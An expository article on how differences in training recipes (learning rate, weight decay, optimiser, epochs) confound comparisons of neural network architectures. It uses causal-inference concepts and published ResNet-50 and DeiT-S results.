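# Hyperparameter Confounds in Comparisons of Neural Network Architectures

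## What an architecture comparison involves

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. To find out whether one network design is better than another, researchers usually train a network of each design on the same data and compare the scores. A difference in scores can be attributed to the designs only if nothing else contributed to it. Often, though, one network had a different learning rate, a longer training run or a newer optimiser, or both had the same settings but these happened to suit one design better. This is a hyperparameter confound, and it can make a design look better or worse than it is.

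### Networks and their structure

The smallest part of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Herberg (2023), in *Lecture Notes*, writes this as $y = \sigma(\sum_i W_i u_i + b)$, where $u$ is the input and $\sigma$ the nonlinear function. The most common choice for $\sigma$ today replaces negative values with zero. The nonlinearity matters because a chain of linear functions is still linear.

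A layer is a group of neurons that take the same input and process it in parallel. Their outputs form a list of numbers, which becomes the input of the next layer. Depth is the number of layers, and width is the number of neurons in a layer. A network's architecture consists of its depth, its width, the types of layer it uses and the connections between them.

Three families of architecture recur in the comparisons that follow.

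- **Multilayer perceptron (MLP).** Every neuron in a layer receives the output of every neuron in the layer before. Nothing in the structure marks which inputs lie near each other, so a pixel's neighbours and a pixel in the far corner enter on equal terms.
- **Convolutional network.** Small filters slide across a grid of data, usually an image, with the same weights at every position. Stacked layers of such filters can pick out patterns that range from simple edges to complex structures, as *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes them.
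- **Transformer.** The design, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation, handles a sequence of items such as words, and its attention layers compute for each position a weighted average over the positions in the sequence, with weights that depend on the content. After each attention layer comes a small MLP that processes every position separately.

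A residual connection is a shortcut that adds a block's input to its output, so that the block computes $y = F(x) + x$ instead of $y = F(x)$. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* after finding that ordinary convolutional networks could get worse as they got deeper. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, their plain 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of the validation images and their plain 34-layer network 28.54%. The deeper network also did worse on its training images, so overfitting does not explain its higher validation error. With residual connections, the 18-layer error was almost unchanged at 27.88%, while the 34-layer error fell to 25.03%.

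Kaiming He and colleagues trained all four networks with the same optimiser, learning rate and weight decay, and the shortcuts added no weights, so little besides the architecture changed. The resulting family is called ResNet, and each network's name includes its depth. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, became a standard point of reference.

### Training as repeated updates

Training starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct answers on the training data. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Moving every weight slightly against its gradient therefore lowers the loss, and training repeats this step many thousands of times. Computing the gradient on the whole dataset at each step would take too much computation, so practitioners use a small random sample, called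 a mini-batch. One full pass through the data is an epoch.

The rule that turns gradients into weight changes is the optimiser. The simplest is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Write $\theta_t$ for the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient on the current mini-batch, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\lambda$ for the strength of weight decay:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,(g_t + \lambda\theta_t) = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\, g_t .$$

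The learning rate scales the step. If it is too small, training is slow; if it is too large, the weights overshoot and the loss can blow up. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. As the second form of the equation shows, in each step a weight loses a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of its value, called the per-step shrinkage, before the gradient acts on it. Weight decay is usually meant to stop the network from fitting accidental patterns in the training data, though Herberg warns that too strong a decay leaves the network unable to fit the data at all.

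SGD with momentum keeps a running total $v$ of past gradients and steps along that total. In the form that PyTorch's *SGD* documentation gives (PyTorch is a widely used software library for training networks), the rule is

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t + g_t + \lambda\theta_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, v_{t+1},$$

with $\mu$ commonly 0.9. If successive gradients point the same way, $v$ builds up to $1/(1-\mu)$ times a single gradient, which is ten times for $\mu = 0.9$. A given $\eta$ thus moves the weights up to ten times as far as it would in plain SGD. The decay term sits inside the running total and builds up in the same way, so the shrinkage in a long run is nearer to $10\,\eta\lambda$ per step than to $\eta\lambda$. Some other libraries multiply by the learning rate before adding to the total. The two versions agree while $\eta$ stays constant and part company when a schedule changes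 it during the run.

AdamW, the customary optimiser for Transformers, adjusts the step for each weight separately. It keeps two running averages, one of the gradient ($m$) and one of its square ($s$):

$$m_{t+1} = \beta_1 m_t + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad s_{t+1} = \beta_2 s_t + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2,$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_{t+1}}{\sqrt{\hat s_{t+1}}+\epsilon}.$$

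The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero: $\hat m_{t+1} = m_{t+1}/(1-\beta_1^{t+1})$, and likewise for $s$ with $\beta_2$. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Dividing by the root of the average square cancels the scale of the gradient, so a weight whose gradients keep the same sign moves by roughly $\eta$ per step whether those gradients are large or small. In SGD, doubling the gradient doubles the step. A learning rate of 0.1 in SGD therefore can't be compared directly with one of 0.001 in AdamW.

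Weight decay differs too. In the two SGD rules it enters through the gradient, which is called coupled weight decay. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that in Adam, the optimiser from which AdamW descends, this method also divides the decay by $\sqrt{\hat s}$, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. The paper's remedy, decoupled weight decay, shrinks the weights directly and keeps the decay out of the averages. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) represents the whole effect as a single factor, $\kappa = 1 - \eta\lambda$, which multiplies the weights at each step.

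Even this definition has two versions. Loshchilov and Hutter's 2017 algorithm does not multiply the decay by the base learning rate, but PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* does. With PyTorch's defaults, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, decay removes one part in 100,000 of a weight per step. With the same $\lambda$, the 2017 algorithm would remove one part in 100. A reader who finds "weight decay 0.01" in a paper therefore has to know which rule the experimenters used.

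Weight decay settings are hard to compare without the optimizer and learning rate, as two published recipes for ResNet-50 show. The original used SGD with momentum 0.9, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.0001$. A later one used AdamW with $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. Although its $\lambda$ is 500 times larger, the AdamW recipe shrinks the weights about half as much per step at those learning rates, by a fraction of 0.00005 compared with about 0.0001 for the original recipe once momentum has built up.

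Hyperparameters are settings, such as $\eta$, $\lambda$ and $\mu$, that the experimenter chooses before training and that training does not change. Herberg also counts the architecture as a hyperparameter, which is reasonable in general but unhelpful in a study of architectures. It is more useful to separate the architecture from the training recipe, which covers every choice about training other than the architecture and the data. The recipe includes the optimiser, the learning rate and its schedule, weight decay, length of training, and augmentation (random changes to the training examples, such as cropping or mixing images).

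### Data, scores and chance

A network that does well on its training examples may have memorised them. Researchers want networks that generalise, meaning that they predict accurately on data that played no part in training. They therefore divide the data into three parts. The training set is used to compute the gradients. To choose hyperparameters, researchers train several networks with different settings and keep the one that scores best on the validation set. The test set is used for the final score. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) mentions a split of 70%, 10% and 20% as a common heuristic, and stresses that the test set should be used only once, at the end. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, likewise warn that a test set that has influenced any decision about the model no longer measures performance on unseen data.

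Practice on ImageNet is looser. The dataset has 1.28 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, and a server reports scores on the test images. But the figures researchers commonly quote for ResNet-50 come from the validation images, which many of them also used to choose their training recipes. The quoted figure is usually top-1 accuracy, the percentage of images for which the class the network scores highest is correct.

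Comparisons also need a baseline, the established network whose score a new one has to beat, and some allowance for chance. The random starting weights and the random order of the mini-batches both depend on a number called the seed, so changing only the seed slightly changes the score. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained ResNet-50 with one recipe and 100 seeds. Accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a mean of 79.72% and a standard deviation of 0.10 points.

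### Accuracy as a function of three things

Wightman and colleagues put the ingredients of a reported score into one expression:

$$\text{accuracy} = f(\mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{N}).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the architecture, $\mathcal{T}$ the training recipe with all its hyperparameters, and $\mathcal{N}$ the measurement noise. They count as noise both the variation between seeds and the upward bias from trying many settings and reporting the best score, since the best score is partly due to luck.

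A claim about architecture is a claim about how $f$ changes when $\mathcal{A}$ changes. To support it directly, an experimenter would change $\mathcal{A}$ and hold $\mathcal{T}$ fixed, or give each architecture the recipe that suits it best. Wightman and colleagues consider the second option ideal but infeasible in full, because it would require searching the whole space of recipes for every design. By their account, researchers mostly take the baseline's score from an older publication. The new network then gets a recent recipe while the old one keeps its years-old recipe, so the gap between their scores reflects progress in both $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{T}$.

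ResNet-50 shows how large the second part can be. Wightman and colleagues found published ImageNet accuracies for this architecture ranging from 75.2% to 79.5%, and their own best recipe reached 80.4%. The table gives the main settings they collected. FixRes, DeiT and FAMS are their labels for three earlier recipes, and LAMB is an optimiser for large mini-batches.

| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Epochs | Optimiser | Learning rate | Weight decay | Top-1 accuracy |
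|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ResNet | 90 | SGD, momentum | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 75.3% |
| PyTorch library | 90 | SGD, momentum | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 76.1% |
| FixRes | 120 | SGD, momentum | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 77.0% |
| DeiT | 300 | AdamW | 0.001 | 0.05 | 78.4% |
| FAMS | 400 | SGD, momentum | 2.0 | 0.0001 | 79.5% |
| Wightman and colleagues, longest | 600 | LAMB | 0.005 | 0.01 | 80.4% |

The original recipe's accuracy is 75.3% in their list, and the bottom of the range is 75.2% in their text, but the difference is negligible. The PyTorch version of ResNet-50 moves one downsampling operation from one convolution to the next, so part of the step from 75.3% to 76.1% may come from architecture. The remaining gain of more than four points, about forty times the standard deviation between seeds, cannot.

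Four points is a large difference in this field. With the older recipes, tripling the depth from 50 to 152 layers raised accuracy from 76.1% to 78.3%. ResNet-50 with the best recipe in the table beats that 152-layer network by two points. A reader who compared these two scores without considering the training would conclude that the extra hundred layers do harm, but with the new recipe the 152-layer network reaches 82.0% and again outperforms ResNet-50.

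The training recipe also affects the gap between architectures. RegNetY-4GF is a later convolutional network that needs about as much computation per image as ResNet-50. Its published accuracy was 79.4%, 3.3 points above the 76.1% of the PyTorch baseline. When Wightman and colleagues trained both networks with their longest recipe, RegNetY-4GF scored 81.5% and ResNet-50 scored 80.4%, which reduced the gap to 1.1 points. The remaining gap suggests that the newer design has some real merit, but it is not a clean measurement of $\mathcal{A}$ either, because they had developed the recipe on ResNet-50 and did not adapt it to RegNetY.

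Teams use published architecture comparisons to choose a network for a product or a starting point for further research, and many of these comparisons use ResNet-50 as the baseline. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) warned that poorly controlled hyperparameters could lead researchers to publish unsound claims about which language model design is better. When they tuned an older design as carefully as newer ones, the older design performed best on two of their three datasets.

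The comparisons also shape theory. When one network generalises and another doesn't, researchers look for the reason in their structural differences and may base a theory of learning on what they find. If the real cause was a weight decay that suited only one of the networks, the theory wrongly attributes the difference in generalisation to architecture.

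## What counts as a confound, and which effect of architecture is measured

A weight decay that suits only one of two networks can affect their comparison in three ways. In statistical terms, it is a confound if the networks used different values, and a rerun with matched values removes the problem. If they already used the same value, the problem is an interaction, and matching can't help. If one network wins because its design tolerates a setting that would severely hurt the other's performance, the setting is a mediator, and there may be no error.

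To distinguish the effects of architecture, let $Y(a, r)$ be the average score, over many seeds, of architecture $a$ trained with recipe $r$. This is the accuracy function of Wightman and colleagues with the noise averaged out. Let $a=0$ be an established network, $a=1$ a new one, $r=0$ an old recipe and $r=1$ a new one.

### Confounds

Published comparisons often set $Y(1,1)$ against $Y(0,0)$. The difference splits into two parts:

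$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,0) = [\,Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\,] + [\,Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)\,].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the architecture when both networks get the new recipe. The second is what the old network would have gained from the new recipe, which does not depend on the new design. Suppose the old network scores 70 with the old recipe and 74 with the new one, while the new network scores 71 and 75. The published gap is 75 − 70 = 5 points, of which the architecture contributes 75 − 74 = 1 and the recipe 74 − 70 = 4.

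A recipe setting confounds a comparison if it differs between the two networks, changing it would change the score, and the architecture did not cause the difference. The second condition excludes harmless differences, such as how often each run writes to its log. The third excludes results of the architecture, such as the training loss after ten epochs. That loss differs between architectures and predicts the final score, but holding it fixed would remove part of the effect under study.

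Statisticians and epidemiologists took some time to arrive at the third condition. They traditionally called a variable a confounder if it was associated with both the exposure (here the architecture) and the outcome (the score). In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain that this definition is inadequate because adjusting for some variables that meet it creates bias instead of removing it. They propose that a confounder must belong to some minimal set of variables that, when held fixed, leaves no confounding. They also require that a confounder precede the exposure, or at least not result from it.

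*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022) describes confounding as the bias that can arise when exposure and outcome share an uncontrolled common cause. In published comparisons of architectures, that common cause is often the date a network was designed. A network designed in 2021 tends to come with a 2021 training recipe, so the date influences both the architecture and, through the recipe, the score.

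Within a single laboratory, the experimenter sets both architecture and recipe, so the engineering sense of "confounding" fits better. *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, defines it as losing the ability to estimate some effects separately. In its example, testing every combination of three factors with two levels each would take eight runs. An engineer can halve that by setting the third factor's level to the product of the other two, but can then estimate only the sum of the third factor's effect and the interaction of the first two. Comparing two training runs that differ in both architecture and recipe is a cruder case of the same problem.

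Statistical adjustment cannot separate the effects of architecture and recipe afterwards, because it needs examples of each architecture trained with each recipe. Igelström and colleagues list this requirement as positivity. If nobody has trained the old network with the new recipe, $Y(0,1)$ is missing, and only another training run can supply it.

Confounds of this kind still occur in careful work. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) compares several designs of adapter, a small network that passes one model's internal activity to another model. The comparison predates the paper's final recipe, and several of the variants also differ in learning rate, in the number of examples processed at once, or in the size of the update that fine-tuning may make to the weights. The paper discloses this and treats comparisons within subgroups with matching settings as more reliable.

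### Interactions

The 70, 74, 71, 75 example has a convenient property, which is that the new design is worth 1 point with either recipe. Change the new network's scores to 69 with the old recipe and 77 with the new one. The new design is now 1 point worse with the old recipe and 3 points better with the new one, so no single number describes the effect of the architecture. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* gives the exact condition. Two factors interact if

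$$Y(1,1) - Y(0,1) \neq Y(1,0) - Y(0,0).$$

An interaction between architecture and hyperparameters is a property of the networks, but it is a mistake to measure the effect of architecture at one hyperparameter setting and report it as the general effect. "Hyperparameter confound" in the broad sense includes this mistake. For example, two networks trained at the same learning rate may differ in how far that rate is from their best rate.

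Normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers flowing through a network to keep them at a standard size, are a clear example. Layer normalisation computes the scale from all the channels of a layer, and group normalisation from smaller groups of channels. In *Understanding Batch Normalization*, Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) trained networks of each kind at four learning rates on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with more epochs at the lower rates.

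| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group normalisation | 93.12% | 91.21% | 90.53% | 84.51% |
| Layer normalisation | 85.40% | 91.68% | 89.46% | 85.10% |

The order changes at every step from left to right. Two of the four gaps are only about half a point and could be due to chance. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* (2026) repeated each of nine combinations of network and dataset 50 times, and the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.69 points. The gap of almost 8 points at a rate of 0.1 is unlikely to be due to chance. A researcher who tested only that rate would think layer normalisation was far worse, but the two designs' best scores differ by 1.4 points.

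Igelström and colleagues point out that whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale of measurement. If a new recipe halves the error of both networks, from 20% to 10% and from 10% to 5%, the gap in error shrinks from 10 points to 5, but the ratio stays at two. A change in which network scores higher is more robust, because it remains under any rescaling that preserves the order of scores.

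### Mediators

A mediator lies on the causal path from exposure to outcome. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (2023), a primer for physics education researchers, gives an example in which a variable $X$ raises an outcome $Y$ directly by 0.35 per unit. Each unit of $X$ also raises a mediator $Z$ by 0.2, and each unit of $Z$ raises $Y$ by 0.65, which adds 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13. The total effect of $X$ is 0.48, but an analyst who holds $Z$ fixed finds only the direct effect of 0.35.

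The learning rate can act as $Z$. Bjorck and colleagues removed batch normalisation from a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and had to cut the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 to keep training from diverging. The network then needed about 2,400 epochs instead of 165 and ended with lower accuracy. When they also trained the normalised network at 0.0001, it did no better than the one without normalisation. They concluded that batch normalisation helps mainly because it permits a higher learning rate. Comparing the two networks only at 0.0001 would suggest that the layer is useless, even though it makes training faster and improves accuracy when the rate can be raised.

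De and Smith (2020), in *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, disputed this account. They trained a 16-layer residual network with and without batch normalisation, tuning the learning rate separately for each version over a wide range of batch sizes. With small batches, the best rates for the two versions were similar and far below the point where training became unstable, yet the normalised network still scored higher. It benefited from a higher rate only with large batches. They argue that batch normalisation helps mainly by shrinking each block's contribution relative to the shortcut around it, which keeps very deep networks trainable.

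To check, they replaced normalisation with a single learned multiplier on each block, starting at zero. On ImageNet with batches of 256, a ResNet-50 with this substitute and added bias terms reached 74.9% accuracy, against 75.0% with batch normalisation. With batches of 4,096, it fell to 70.8%, while batch normalisation reached 74.9%.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bjorck and colleagues used 110 layers, while De and Smith used 16 in their batch-size experiment. De and Smith also tested networks with 100 layers. At that depth, a network with only a fixed rescaling of each block, and neither normalisation nor the substitute multiplier, had a best learning rate about sixteen times lower than the normalised network's and scored 88.9% against 94.7%. So how much of normalisation's benefit comes from allowing a higher learning rate depends on depth and batch size.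 *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) likewise treats the higher stable rate as essential for efficient training with large batches but of no practical benefit with small ones.

A learning rate can be a mediator or a confound, depending on how a person or search program chose it. If they followed a stated rule to pick the best rate for each network, the rate depends on the architecture, and part of the architecture's effect passes through it. The same numerical difference in rates confounds the comparison if one team used 0.1 and another 0.001 out of habit.

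Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, supplies names for the quantities involved. Pearl's example is a drug that causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which may in turn change how well the drug works. The total effect compares treated and untreated patients who take aspirin as they normally would. The controlled direct effect compares them at an aspirin dose that the experimenter fixes for everyone. With $r^*(a)$ for the best recipe for architecture $a$, the counterparts here are

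$$\text{total effect} = Y(1, r^*(1)) - Y(0, r^*(0)), \qquad \text{controlled direct effect at } r = Y(1, r) - Y(0, r).$$

Pearl also defines a natural direct effect, which holds the mediator at the value it would have had without the treatment. Measuring it here means training both networks with the old network's best recipe, $r^*(0)$.

Calculus shows when these quantities nearly agree. Let $x$ measure a small change in design and $z^*(x)$ the best learning rate for that design. By the chain rule,

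$$\frac{d}{dx}Y(x, z^*(x)) = \frac{\partial Y}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial Y}{\partial z}\,\frac{dz^*}{dx}.$$

If $Y$ has a smooth maximum at $z^*$, then $\partial Y/\partial z = 0$ there and the last term vanishes. So if the shared learning rate was already the best for the original network, retuning it after a small enough change in design gains almost nothing. This argument fails for large changes. It also fails when the best rate is at the limit of stability, because the score is still rising with the rate at that point. De and Smith found that this happened in unnormalised networks with large batches but not with small ones.

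### Three kinds of comparison

In a same-settings comparison, both networks get identical hyperparameter values. The comparison measures the controlled direct effect of architecture at one recipe, that is, which network does better with those values. *Preparation of Fractal-Inspired Computational Architectures for Advanced Large Language Model Analysis* (2025) trained more than 1,200 networks with one SGD configuration and justified this as a matter of fairness. Using one configuration rules out different settings as an explanation, but the chosen values may have suited some designs better than others.

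The difference matters when same-settings results are used as an answer key. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models and human researchers can predict which of three training set-ups will score best. In the architecture-only questions, the three candidates share an optimiser and its settings, and the correct answer is the network that wins on all ten seeds. Using ten seeds guards well against luck, but the answer key may still count a network as a loser when it would win at a different learning rate. A test-taker therefore has to predict how well each network suits the shared optimiser and settings, as well as how good its design is.

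In a customary-settings comparison, each network gets the hyperparameter values usual for its kind. This shows how the networks compare as practitioners normally train them, which is often what someone choosing an off-the-shelf model wants to know. *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?* trains a ResNet-18 with SGD for 100 to 200 epochs, and a small Transformer and a modern convolutional network with AdamW and heavy augmentation for 300 epochs. Fifty runs per combination make the averages precise, but more seeds would not show how much of any gap comes from the design rather than the optimiser or the extra epochs.

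*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) measures how far the direction of training persists over time in two Transformers and a ResNet, each trained at its own standard learning rate. The Transformers show more persistence throughout, about 0.60 against 0.52 around epoch 40. The paper appropriately calls this an architecture-associated contrast and states that the comparison does not isolate architecture.

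Customary settings mislead most when researchers have spent years tuning one kind of network but not the other. The settings then reflect the history of the field more than what works best for the network.

A tuned comparison gives each network the best hyperparameter values found for it with a stated amount of search. It estimates the total effect of architecture, including any advantage a design gains by tolerating better settings. The amount of search has to be part of the definition. Igelström and colleagues require an exposure to be well defined, so that each level of it has one outcome, and "tuned" could refer to many different procedures if the search space and number of trials aren't given. A tuned comparison misleads if one network gets more search than the other, or if the search doesn't reach the values one of them needs.

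### Scientific, nuisance and fixed hyperparameters

A researcher who wants a tuned comparison still has to decide which hyperparameters to tune. *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, part of Google's *Deep Learning Tuning Playbook* (Godbole and colleagues, 2023), sorts hyperparameters by their role in an experiment. A scientific hyperparameter is one whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. A nuisance hyperparameter is one that the experimenter must optimise separately for each value of the scientific one to make the comparison fair. A fixed hyperparameter keeps one value throughout, so the conclusions may not hold for other values.

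The guide's example asks whether a model with more hidden layers has a lower validation error. The number of layers is the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because the best rate generally depends on the architecture, so the experimenter has to tune it separately for each number of layers. The activation function (the nonlinear function in each neuron) can stay fixed if earlier experiments showed that the best choice does not depend on depth, or if the researcher accepts a conclusion that covers only one activation function. Otherwise it is also a nuisance hyperparameter.

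A setting's category depends on its role in the experiment, so the category can change when the question changes. In a comparison of two activation functions, the activation function is a scientific hyperparameter.

With unlimited computing power, every hyperparameter except the scientific ones could be treated as a nuisance hyperparameter, and the conclusions would need no caveats about fixed values. On a real budget, each additional nuisance hyperparameter makes the search sparser, and a sparse search may miss the good settings for one of the networks. Google advises fixing a hyperparameter when the resulting caveat is less of a problem than the extra tuning, and being most reluctant to fix one that interacts strongly with the scientific hyperparameter. Its example is weight decay, whose best strength usually depends on model size, so comparing sizes at a single strength would not reveal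 much.

The guide also warns against treating two settings as the same because they share a name. Good learning rates for Adam and for SGD with momentum typically differ by several orders of magnitude, so using a learning rate of 0.001 for both networks is no evidence that the settings matched if the optimisers differed.

In these terms, a same-settings comparison treats the whole recipe as fixed, and a tuned comparison treats at least part of it as a nuisance. A customary-settings comparison does neither, since the recipe varies with the architecture and nobody has tuned it for the comparison. Google presents the playbook as the opinions of five practitioners, "not any sort of objective truth", but using its scheme requires researchers to state what they held fixed.

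### ResNet-50 against DeiT-S

An experiment by Wightman and colleagues shows all three problems on a small scale. It compares ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million weights, with DeiT-S, which has 22.0 million. DeiT-S is a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a Transformer processes words. The team put significant effort into finding the best training recipe for each network, with 300 epochs and the same batch size for both. They then trained both networks with both the ResNet-50 recipe, A2, and the DeiT-S recipe, T2. T2 was a serious attempt, raising DeiT-S from its originally published accuracy of 79.8% to 80.4%.

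They scored each run on the usual ImageNet validation images and on ImageNet-V2, a separate set of 10,000 images.

| Test images | Recipe used for both networks | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | A2, tuned for ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| Validation | T2, tuned for DeiT-S | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| ImageNet-V2 | A2, tuned for ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 68.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | T2, tuned for DeiT-S | 67.9% | 69.2% |

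The lead of DeiT-S over ResNet-50 depends on which cells a reader subtracts.

| Comparison | Validation | ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same settings, both with A2 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Same settings, both with T2 | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Tuned, each with its own recipe | +0.5 | +1.3 |

On the validation images, ResNet-50 does better than DeiT-S when both are trained with A2, but worse when both are trained with T2. Either comparison could truthfully be described as using identical training for the two networks.

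The seed study helps show which of these gaps are larger than the variation between seeds. The 100 ResNet-50 runs described earlier used A2, and their accuracy on the validation images had a standard deviation of 0.10 points. If DeiT-S varies about as much, which Wightman and colleagues did not measure, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.14 points. The 1.2-point lead is far larger than that, but the 0.3-point lead of ResNet-50 is only about two standard deviations. The main experiments all used seed 0, which gave ResNet-50 a score of 79.85%, or 0.13 points above its average over the 100 seeds. Measured from that average, its lead is about 0.1 points, so the two networks are nearly tied with A2 and the apparent reversal is weaker than the table suggests.

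The interaction itself is clear. Moving from A2 to T2 changes the gap by 1.5 points, about seven times the change that chance would typically produce across four runs.

The ranking changes on ImageNet-V2, where DeiT-S is ahead under both recipes. Scores there are noisier, with a standard deviation of 0.23 between seeds, so the 0.2-point lead under A2 is within the noise, but the 1.3-point lead under T2 is about four standard deviations of the difference. For ResNet-50, A2's advantage over T2 falls from 0.7 points on the validation images to zero on ImageNet-V2. Wightman and colleagues chose their recipes by validation score, so part of that advantage may be specific to those images, though the noise on ImageNet-V2 is too large to be sure.

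The table also shows why subtraction doesn't isolate the recipe's effect. The tuned gap is +0.5 and the gap with A2 is −0.3, which leaves +0.8 for the recipe. DeiT-S gains that 0.8 when its recipe changes from A2 to T2, but ResNet-50 loses 0.7 from the same change. Igelström and colleagues warn that when exposure (here, architecture) and mediator (the recipe) interact, the total effect minus a controlled direct effect has no meaningful causal interpretation.

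Training two networks with the same recipe therefore does not make a comparison neutral, and the choice of recipe can matter more than the choice of network. Wightman and colleagues trained the same small Transformer with two other recipes that they had tuned on ResNet-50. With the 600-epoch recipe, the Transformer scored 80.6% and ResNet-50 scored 80.4%. With the 100-epoch recipe, which also uses smaller training images, the Transformer scored 73.8% and ResNet-50 scored 78.1%. The 600-epoch recipe gave ResNet-50 its best score but left a larger Transformer, ViT-B, 1.4 points below its previously published score.

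### Architecture and recipe as one system

Wightman and colleagues conclude that architecture and training "should be optimized jointly". The best training recipe for one architecture may not be the best for another, and users only deploy trained networks. On this view, an architecture and its training recipe should be judged together.

Dai, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *FBNetV3*, built a search on the same principle. They first trained two enlarged versions of an 18-layer ResNet, one wider and one deeper. The wider network scored 70.8% and the deeper one 70.7% with one recipe, and 73.3% and 73.8% with another. The 0.1-point difference is within noise, so the change is best read as a tie becoming a half-point lead for depth. An automated search using only the first recipe would have had no reason to prefer the deeper network. They therefore trained a small network to predict accuracy from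 the architecture and recipe together, and used it to search for the best pair.

Theorists and engineers both have reasons to isolate the effect of architecture. A theorist who wants to know why a design works needs to separate the design from the learning rate that came with it. De and Smith's one-multiplier substitute for batch normalisation came from this kind of separation. Engineers use architectures on new datasets, where the old training recipe may not apply. Pearl illustrates the value of isolating a direct effect with a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots directly but also prevents some by preventing pregnancies. The pill's total effect depends on how likely the women are to become pregnant, whereas its direct effect reflects a stable biological relationship that carries over between populations.

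*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) suggests that architecture can matter a good deal in its own right. It describes a system in which a language model proposes both the architecture and the recipe. To separate their contributions, the paper froze the first proposed architecture and let the model tune only the recipe for 160 evaluations. Scores improved on all six tasks, but searching over architectures improved them far more on five. When retrained with the fixed recipe of a rival system, einspace, the final architectures still beat einspace on four of the six tasks. On one task, the system trained for 1,000 epochs and einspace for 200, and the paper acknowledges that the longer training probably explains part of the gap.

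Both positions have drawbacks. Anyone who judges only pairs can't say why a pair won. It is also infeasible to find the best possible pair, since the space that Dai and colleagues searched contains about $10^{17}$ architectures and $10^7$ recipes. A reported winner is the best pair found with a certain search budget. Recipes are also less specific to their networks than the strong version of the argument implies. Dai and colleagues tuned a recipe for a single compact network, and it raised the accuracy of other common networks by up to 5.7 points.

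Anyone who measures the effect of architecture alone has to name the training recipe, because no recipe is neutral. *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* (2026) measures how far the effects of recipe changes carry over from one architecture to another. Across 190 pairs of architectures on CIFAR-10, the effects of the same recipe changes had an average rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 would mean that the changes ranked in the same order on both networks. The correlation fell to 0.19 after the part linked to the effective learning rate was removed.

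Calculating the percentage of variation in scores due to architecture doesn't solve the problem either. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) analysed experiments that AI agents had run on detecting vehicle collisions, and attributed 94% of the variation in scores to architecture. With an equal number of runs from each architecture, the share dropped to 50%. Both figures also depend on which hyperparameter values the agents tried. The training recipe would have looked unimportant if they had tried only sensible learning rates, and decisive if they had included a few disastrous ones.

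## Why the same learning rate and weight decay can act differently on two networks

A learning rate η and weight decay λ that suit ResNet-50 can work poorly for DeiT-S because they only partly determine each update. The optimiser multiplies η by gradients, whose size depends on the network, and the effect of the resulting step depends on the size of the weights. With some optimisers, the fraction of a weight that decay removes also depends on the gradients. We can use the update rules to work out when equal values of η and λ have equal effects on two networks.

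### Coupled decay depends on the gradients

Coupled weight decay adds the decay term to the gradient, so the optimiser transforms both in the same way. The weights therefore shrink by a fraction ηλ per step in plain SGD but about 10ηλ with momentum of 0.9.

Adam keeps an average of recent gradients in which the weightings sum to one, so a slowly changing decay term passes through at its full size, $\lambda\theta$, without the tenfold build-up. Adam then multiplies by η and divides by $\sqrt{\hat s}$, the typical size of that weight's gradients. The per-step shrinkage is therefore about

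$$\frac{\eta\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat s}}.$$

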